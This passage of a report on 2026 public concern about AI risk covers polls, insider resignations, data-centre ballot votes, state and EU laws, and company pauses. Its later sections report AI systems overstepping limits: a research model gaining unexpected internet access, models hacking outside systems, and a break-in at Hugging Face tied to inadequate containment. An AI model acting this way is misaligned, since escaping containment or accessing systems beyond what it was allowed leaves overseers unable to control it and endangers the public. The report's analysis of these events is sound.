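The 1988 list also included officials who resign "in conscience", which people may take to mean that those in charge are hiding the danger and do not deserve trust. Coxon's case is more about distrust than concealment, because Anthropic's leaders had said for years that AI might be catastrophic. In the same month Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. Coxon accused people who admitted the danger of carrying on regardless and, as Landymore reports, said the company was "gambling with our lives".

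Robinson's departure is closer to the original idea. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's models, so they rely on its safety reports. Criticism from the person in charge of those reports gives outsiders a reason to doubt them.

The timing is weak evidence, but it suggests that the resignation in September did more than the break-in to make AI a national story. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. No poll can separate the effect of the essay from that of the resignation, and Robinson left too late to have affected most of the September polls. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but without an earlier figure for comparison, this does not show that the resignations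 damaged trust.

### Informed warning or self-interested publicity?

During the GM scare, companies and most official scientists said the food was safe, while campaigners and a few dissenting scientists raised the alarm. Many of the loudest warnings about AI come from its developers. In the amplification framework, this makes them both the source of the hazard and a station that amplifies concern about it.

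People inside AI companies who warn about the technology may know more about it than anyone else, because they see models before the public does and watch them fail safety tests. Some also speak out against their own interests. An employee who resigns gives up a salary, and a chief executive who calls for a slowdown risks regulation.

The other reading is that AI companies benefit from public fear of their products. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Strict rules can favour large companies that can afford to follow them, much as the cost of GM approvals kept out small seed breeders. Talk of future catastrophe may also draw attention away from complaints about a company's current conduct.

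Most of the public does not accept the cynical view that AI leaders warn of existential risk as a marketing stunt. In the Politico poll, 26 percent held that view. Someone who leaves Anthropic and denounces it is probably not trying to publicize the company, although they may want attention for themselves. A chief executive's warning could be either sincere or marketing, and what the company does next is better evidence than the warning. Some companies did pause or delay some of their work in 2026.

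The alarmed insiders also do not speak for every expert. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short descriptions of what AI might do. Each person rated 15 of the 71 descriptions, which ranged from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. This resembles the older disputes over technology, but the study averaged across a wide range of uses, so an expert could be relaxed about most of them and still very worried about a few.

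Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman applied the amplification framework to AI several years before the letters, in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2019). They studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential danger, an association that became popular from late 2014. Since no disaster had occurred, they concluded that experts' public statements had driven this perception. Twitter users are not typical of the public, but the finding shows that expert warnings were shaping the discussion long before ChatGPT.

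The incidents of 2026 changed this somewhat. After the break-in, people warning about a loss of control could point to a real event.

### News coverage and the distraction argument

An analysis of three decades of *New York Times* articles, summarized by Brauner and colleagues, found more optimism than pessimism about AI, although worries about losing control of it grew in the later years. Other research they review found that news reports tended to stress AI's benefits and play down its risks.

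After ChatGPT's release, newspapers ran more stories about AI and their headlines became more negative, especially in the regional press. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) describes the study that found this, in which Pablo Sanguinetti and Bella Palomo built an "AI anxiety index" from newspaper headlines. The index measured how far headlines presented AI as an opaque, independent force outside human control. Volume and dramatization are two of the attributes that strengthen a signal in the framework. But headlines are usually more dramatic than their articles, and the study did not measure what readers came to believe.

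Some critics of the coverage argued instead that stories about extinction distracted people from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then rated their concern about various dangers.

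Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe whatever they had read, which agrees with the YouGov figures from 2026.

This is strong evidence against the idea that an individual can worry about only one kind of risk at a time. It is weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited time and space. A newspaper has only one front page, and a parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction cannot spend that month on biased hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions soon after people read a few headlines, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage.

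### What weakens concern

More than a billion people now use AI, and familiarity often makes a hazard seem smaller. Brauner and colleagues cite a review of many studies which found that familiarity and trust reduced the perceived risk of AI built for specific tasks. American surveys show a similar pattern. In June 2025, 27 percent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47 percent of all adults. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, the figures were 29 percent for heavy users and 54 percent for people who had not used AI in the past month.

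However, people who dislike AI are less likely to use it, so these gaps do not show that using it calms people. Use may not keep growing, either. The share of Annenberg's respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent between the two waves. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42 percent of people deliberately limited their AI use, largely because they worried about privacy and security.

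Fear of extinction may follow a different pattern. In 2023 YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Early users may have read more about the subject, or seeing what the tools could do may have made the warnings more believable. Using a chatbot to write a shopping list can make AI seem ordinary, but it gives people little evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

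Using AI may also make people more confident in their understanding of it than they should be. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Random guessing would give an average score of 50 percent. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, but daily users scored 49 percent on average, compared with 48 percent for all respondents.

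Visible benefits probably weaken opposition more than reassurance does, as they did with GM food. Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people in Germany and found that perceived benefit was a stronger predictor than perceived risk of how positively people judged a statement about AI (standardized coefficients of 0.71 and −0.50). These figures compare the average ratings of 71 statements, so they show which uses of AI people like, not how one person's mind changes. People also expect more benefit in some areas than in others. In the Annenberg surveys, 57 percent expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 12 percent expected it to be good for jobs.

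YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns about privacy and trust. In 1999 supermarkets dropped GM ingredients because anxious customers could easily shop elsewhere, but an AI company has less reason to change course if its anxious customers keep using its products.

Finally, repeated warnings may lose their force when no disaster follows. The dip in fear of extinction in 2024 fits this explanation, though quiet years are weak evidence that such a warning was wrong. Suppose the chance of extinction over a decade is 10 percent, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, and is spread evenly over the ten years. The chance of getting through the first three years is then:

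0.9^(3/10) ≈ 97%

Three uneventful years are therefore almost as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong. The surveys cannot show whether people became less afraid because nothing had happened or because the subject had dropped out of the news. But most of the fear had returned by June 2025, a year before the break-in at Hugging Face.

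## Local opposition to AI data centres in the United States

The clearest case so far of concern about AI turning into binding restrictions comes from American towns. Many of them have tried to keep out data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, lists the other 40 results for Ballotpedia, an election reference site:

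| What voters decided | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| To ban all data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| To ban most or only large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| To halt development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| To bring in zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| To require a public vote on large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| To demand financial guarantees in return for tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
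| To refuse rezoning, a new land use or a negotiated outline | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| To advise officials against data centres | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |

Thirty-one of these votes had legal force. The list is probably incomplete, since The Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* reports bans in at least eight Maine towns, one permanent and seven temporary.

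The places that voted were not typical. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of the total, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Most of the votes therefore took place where opponents had already organized. But within each town, the measures reached everyone who voted in the midterms, whereas the GM Nation? questionnaire reached only people who chose to fill it in. Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data centre development. Nationally, a similar share, 71 percent, told Gallup that they opposed AI data centres in their own area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*.

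### From proposal to vote in Janesville

General Motors ran an assembly plant in Janesville, Wisconsin, from 1919 to 2008, and the city now owns the empty site. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Janesville Moves Forward With Data Center Plans* (2025) reports that the city council approved a letter of intent with a Colorado developer, Viridian, in November 2025, although residents spoke against it. Viridian proposed 11 buildings with a demand of 800 megawatts, according to Ballotpedia. At full power, they would use as much electricity as about 650,000 average American homes.

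Opponents petitioned for a ballot measure, and on 21 January 2026 the city clerk certified 3,927 signatures. The measure requires the city to hold a public vote before it approves any project worth more than $450 million on the undeveloped parts of the site. If voters reject a plan, the next one needs another vote.

Viridian's proposal had failed by November, but 62.82 percent of Janesville voters still backed the measure, according to *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026). Cathy Erdman, a campaign volunteer, said the measure would make the city's decisions more accountable. Business groups replied that cleaning up the site would already cost $30 million and that the risk of losing a vote would drive investors elsewhere. Their objection has some merit because the rule also covers factories and housing.

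Harwood rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 votes to 105, but the vote was not a clear endorsement of data centres. The reviews would not have applied to the data centre already under construction there, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The mayor, who opposed the measure, also disputed that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres.

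### How the opposition grew

In a 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby and 42 percent were opposed. Gallup's 71 percent comes from a different question, so comparing the two polls gives only a rough measure of the change in opinion. The 12-point rise in the 2026 Annenberg survey is better evidence of a change, because the same people answered both times.

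Voters began to act on this before November. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle was under construction, restricted tax-increment financing. Such financing lets a city pay for roads and pipes with the extra property tax that a development is expected to bring. The city had approved a $458 million financing district, and 66.4 percent of voters chose to require public approval for future districts above $10 million, according to Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026). In June, 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban on data centres that only another vote can lift, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before its November votes, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already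 has 125 local data center moratoriums*.

States followed more slowly. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. Mills wanted an exemption for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Governor-elect Hannah Pingree has said she would sign a ban.

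On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on state environmental permits for those that can use at least 50 megawatts. She cited rising utility bills and the depletion of natural resources (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). The order pauses only incomplete applications, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (*New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*), so developers with complete ones could continue.

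### Why concern led to restrictions

A data centre is a building on a known piece of land, so people can see what they are opposing. Its neighbours put up with the noise and compete with it for water and power, while its customers may live anywhere. People were already worried about the cost of electricity. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mahoney that voters brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. In the terms of the amplification framework, warnings about data centres had strong resonance.

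Secrecy also gave the projects a high signal value, because people who discover that their mayor has signed a secrecy agreement may reasonably wonder what else they have not heard. The mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo signed non-disclosure agreements with the developer, Applied Digital, in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for stricter reviews, told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*) that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. Applied Digital replied that it holds town halls and other public meetings well beyond what the law requires.

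Secrecy helped to defeat a $12 billion data centre project in DeForest, a Wisconsin village of 12,000. Village officials met the developer, QTS, for seven months before they announced the project. They negotiated unusually good terms, including a guarantee worth about $12 million a year in property tax, payments for the local river and affordable housing, and protection for electricity customers. The tax came to about $1,000 a year per resident, though schools and other public bodies would have shared it. The agreement got little attention, and the village dropped the project in January 2026, a day after journalists reported on secret data centre talks across the state. *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026) attributes the opposition to anger about the secrecy, outright objections to data centres and misinformation about their effects.

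Local opposition to data centres produced binding rules only because residents had the power to refuse, but some challenges failed. In Marana, Arizona, opponents collected about 2,800 signatures against a rezoning, but the town clerk rejected them because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data centre's tax incentives. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records both cases.

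Like data centres, GM field trials in Britain were visible and local, and neighbouring organic farmers feared that GM pollen would reach their crops. But the national government licensed the trials, so a village that objected could not vote them down. Some protesters pulled up the plants instead, and in 2000 a jury acquitted Greenpeace activists of criminal damage after they attacked a field of GM maize in Norfolk. The campaign against GM crops succeeded mainly through supermarkets and European governments, whereas opponents of data centres could use ordinary planning and tax law.

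### How much of this is fear of AI?

Much of the opposition would make sense even if the buildings had nothing to do with AI. People in Harwood worried about noise, water, air quality, traffic and electricity bills, which could be concerns at many large industrial sites. The rules in Janesville and Port Washington do not single out AI or data centres. A new rule in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

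In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centres rose while the share of people expecting AI to harm the country barely changed. This is the best evidence that the two concerns can change independently, so a general rise in fear of AI cannot explain the growing opposition.

Political differences also suggest that fear of extinction plays a small part in this opposition. Liberals are now much more worried than conservatives that AI will end humanity, but Gallup found broad opposition to local data centres across the political spectrum. In Michigan's August primaries, critics of data centres won in both parties, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*.

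Still, attitudes to AI may affect how people weigh the local drawbacks. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs has less reason to put up with a humming data centre next door than someone who expects it to cure diseases. In April the pollster Charles Franklin told Wisconsin Public Radio that it was hard to find any group in the state that supported data centres, or leaders explaining their benefits. Opponents of GM food similarly mostly saw no use for it.

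*Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. The result combines the two subjects, so it cannot show which mattered more. A survey experiment could separate them by describing the same building to some people as an AI data centre and to others as a warehouse or a factory.

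### Bills, water, jobs and taxes

The evidence that data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is high. In 2025 its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of one year's auction. Utilities pass this cost on to homes and businesses.

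However, Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price rises. A grid has large fixed costs, which new customers can help to pay. The two findings are compatible, because new demand can lower the average price while a grid has spare capacity but raises prices when the grid needs new power stations and lines.

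Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. In 2024 the state legislature's audit commission concluded that data centres were paying their share of electricity costs at that time, but warned that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040.

The commission also found that most of Virginia's data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water supplied by The Dalles, a small town in Oregon. The town released the figure only after a legal fight with a newspaper. Some designs use much less water by cooling with air, but they usually need more electricity.

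The local economic case for data centres rests more on tax revenue than on jobs. The Virginia commission estimated that a typical data centre employs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction but only about 50 once it is running. In the Virginia localities with established data centres, the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. That money can pay for schools or lower other taxes, but a town that uses tax breaks to attract a developer gives up some of it.

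### Do the restrictions stop construction?

Some restrictions have stopped particular projects. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* reports that the Monterey Park ban covered at least one project that was nearly ready to build. *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reports that a ban passed in November in Trenton, Ohio, blocks the city from annexing 600 acres for an Amazon project. The ban also leaves the future of another site, already under construction, in doubt.

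The national effect is harder to measure. *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), from the trade publication Bisnow, puts the development halted in New York at $10 billion, but a project delayed for a year may still go ahead. The law firm Linklaters reports that data centres had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of demand to the state's grid. These requests overstate what companies will build, because developers often apply in several places for one project.

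The Washington Examiner cites an estimate that more than 1,500 data centres are in development across the country. Even if each of the 31 binding votes in November had stopped a separate project, they would have stopped only about 2 percent of these. The actual share was smaller because four of the votes concerned a single proposal in Wilmington, Ohio. Council and state moratoriums add to the total, and the risk of a hostile vote may discourage developers from applying.

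Companies can also move. Critics of Maine's bill argued that it would push projects into neighbouring states, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). After DeForest refused QTS, other Wisconsin communities were still considering data centres, although nobody has shown that these were replacements for the QTS project.

Opposition sometimes changes how companies build and pay for data centres instead of stopping them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex land for a data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city, and switched to a design that needs far less water. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. These changes address complaints about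 water and bills, but they don't help a voter whose main worry is AI itself, because a company can train the same model in another town.

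## How far public concern about AI has become law or company restraint

Local votes can keep out a data centre, but changing how companies train AI models requires laws aimed at developers or restraint by the developers themselves. Both now exist. But work on the most ambitious law, the European Union's AI Act, began before the alarm of 2023, and the EU postponed a large part of it in 2026 as warnings about AI increased.

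### The EU started early and then postponed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and requires only disclosure or nothing at all for most others. The Commission was responding to older complaints about biased decisions and surveillance, so the later fear of runaway AI cannot explain the proposal.

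That fear may have influenced EU governments and the European Parliament when they added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Governments had begun discussing such systems in 2021, but Parliament settled its position in June 2023, two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction.

The final Act appeared in July 2024, and two years later the EU rewrote its timetable. Parliament approved the changes, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, records. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' approval on 29 June. The current dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026:

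| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| New bans added in 2026 | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

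One reason for the delay was that the official technical standards were not ready. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the Act. The Commission requested them in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The EU also wanted to reduce the burden on European companies. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so they only give the EU more time.

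Public worry did not prevent the delay, but the EU kept the duties for general-purpose models, the rules that bear most directly on fears of catastrophe. Alarm did quickly produce a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. Around New Year 2026, users of the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children, and Parliament voted for the ban within six months. The victims were identifiable, and few companies wanted to defend the product.

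### California and New York

California's legislature passed the first major American bill on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

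Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, be able to shut the model down, pay for outside audits | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
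| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation that caused harm | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the fine for even the cheapest of them could have reached $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53. The later laws depend more on disclosure, which gives regulators, journalists and employees a published promise to hold a company to.

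The timing of these laws matches public fear only loosely. Lawmakers introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, after the public letters, so the alarm of 2023 probably contributed to it. But Americans' fear of extinction had only partly returned to its 2023 level when California and New York passed their laws in 2025. SB 53 became law largely because it required less of companies than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

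States responded quickly to the alarm of September 2026. Newsom signed an order on 18 September to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and four days later Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that potential presidential candidates had "rushed in recent weeks" to release proposals. Politicians who may run in 2028 evidently think voters care about the issue.

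### Attempts to override the states

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders tried again in November, but they failed to get it into the annual defence bill.

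In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration disliked. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has since contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, published in October 2026, treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

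The most recent serious attempt in Congress was a draft published in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would override state laws for three years and set federal rules in their place. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By late October Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law, so the California and New York laws remained in place. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the varied state rules to outlast November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could set a federal standard.

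These failures matter because a federal override could undo the main American laws on frontier AI without anyone having to argue against safety. Supporters of an override reasonably complain about the cost of obeying up to 50 different laws. But a federal law that blocked the states' rules and added only weak ones would leave less regulation than there is now.

### What Washington did after the warnings

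In June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government review their most powerful models before release. Participation is voluntary. A draft published in May had allowed 90 days for the review. After resistance from industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, the signed order cut this to 30 days, according to PPC Land, a news site.

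The main response to the events of the summer and September was also voluntary. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as making self-regulation the official answer to a run of safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

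Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the proposal closest to the language of alarm. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that they called for a ban on superintelligence in early September, after a series of cyberattacks that used AI. They published their bill on 23 September. The warnings clearly came before the proposal, and Sanders cited the "frightening" news stories. But he had already been the first member of Congress to demand a halt to building data centres, so the events of the summer strengthened a campaign that was under way.

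Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their own summary, set out what the bill would do:

- permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies
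- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The first definition is a problem because it could cover current models. They already match people at many kinds of mental work, and a prosecutor could argue that the range is broad enough to qualify. The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill would outlaw systems people already use.

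When the bill came out, Republicans controlled Congress, and lawmakers could not agree on far milder rules. Bullis (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress, some meant to help the industry grow. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, but Trump opposes a slowdown and can veto a bill, which would take two-thirds of each chamber to override. In November, Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI).

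### Lawsuits and school bans

States can act without Congress. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A lawsuit can use existing law and applies to a specific event, so the state does not have to define superintelligence. The state still has to prove its case, which may take years. If it wins, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their models better.

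In September, the largest American school district, New York City, banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and the second largest, Los Angeles, announced a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026). These decisions are binding and affect a great many children, but they concern learning, and a developer can obey them without changing how it trains a model. Like the towns that refused data centres, school boards control the place where people meet the technology.

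### Why worry moves Washington so little

Policy sensitivity was high in Britain during the GM food scare. Several things make the American government less responsive to public opinion on AI.

*Competition with China* is the reason Trump gives most often. In May he cancelled a signing ceremony for the review order and said he did not want to get "in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The argument has some force. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it alone paused for long. The usual answer is to negotiate, as Sanders proposes, citing Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union as a model. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The public seems less concerned about the rivalry than officials are. In the AP-NORC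 poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, slightly fewer than half of Americans considered competing with China highly important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

*Dependence on AI investment* makes a slowdown expensive for any government. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the benefit, because companies import much of the equipment, but a sudden stop in spending would hurt the economy. After the midterms, technology shares lost $2.5 trillion within days, according to Smith, who thinks the prospect of a Democratic Congress was part of the reason. Pension funds hold many of these shares, so millions of voters who fear AI also stand to lose money if its growth slows.

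*Lobbying and election spending* have grown with the industry. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025, on all subjects. Election money is larger:

| Donor or fund | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, backed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025 | To elect candidates who favour light, national AI rules |
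| Meta | $65 million committed by February 2026 | To support candidates friendly to AI in state elections |
| Anthropic | $20 million given in February 2026 | To fund Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules |

The first two sums together are more than nine times the third. Leading the Future named Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress, as its first target. Other legislators could see from this that sponsoring an AI safety bill could bring them a well-funded opponent.

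Spending figures cannot show that anyone changed a vote, and the industry has lost some important votes, including one in the Senate by 99–1. The shortened review period in Trump's order is better evidence of influence, because the draft drew objections and the final text was weaker.

*The lack of a trusted party* also protects politicians. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI. A president can survive a bad rating on an issue if voters do not expect the other party to do better. For the same reason, a party that won voters' trust on AI could gain a good deal.

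Public opinion can still influence Washington. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI in mid-September but had no quick way to do so. This had not led to a law by early December.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause

AI companies can act faster than Congress, and two did in late 2026. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment methods and its security against model theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also withholding new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment,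 it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

OpenAI's restraint followed specific failures. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reports that the company announced a two-week pause in some training on 18 August, the month after the Hugging Face break-in. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. It also requires an evidence-based safety argument and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

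Public concern may have prompted these actions, since both companies took them during or soon after the alarm of September. But OpenAI's stated reason is sufficient without it, because a model getting onto the internet unexpectedly is a good reason to stop regardless of public opinion. Basu, however, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the company changed its conduct only after a public failure, despite the earlier private warnings. That could be because the failure was public or simply because it was a failure.

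Anthropic's case is harder to judge because it had no incident to respond to. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was moving too fast for political institutions, so these views were not new in the autumn. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But delaying a model gives competitors a chance to catch up, which investors would not normally welcome.

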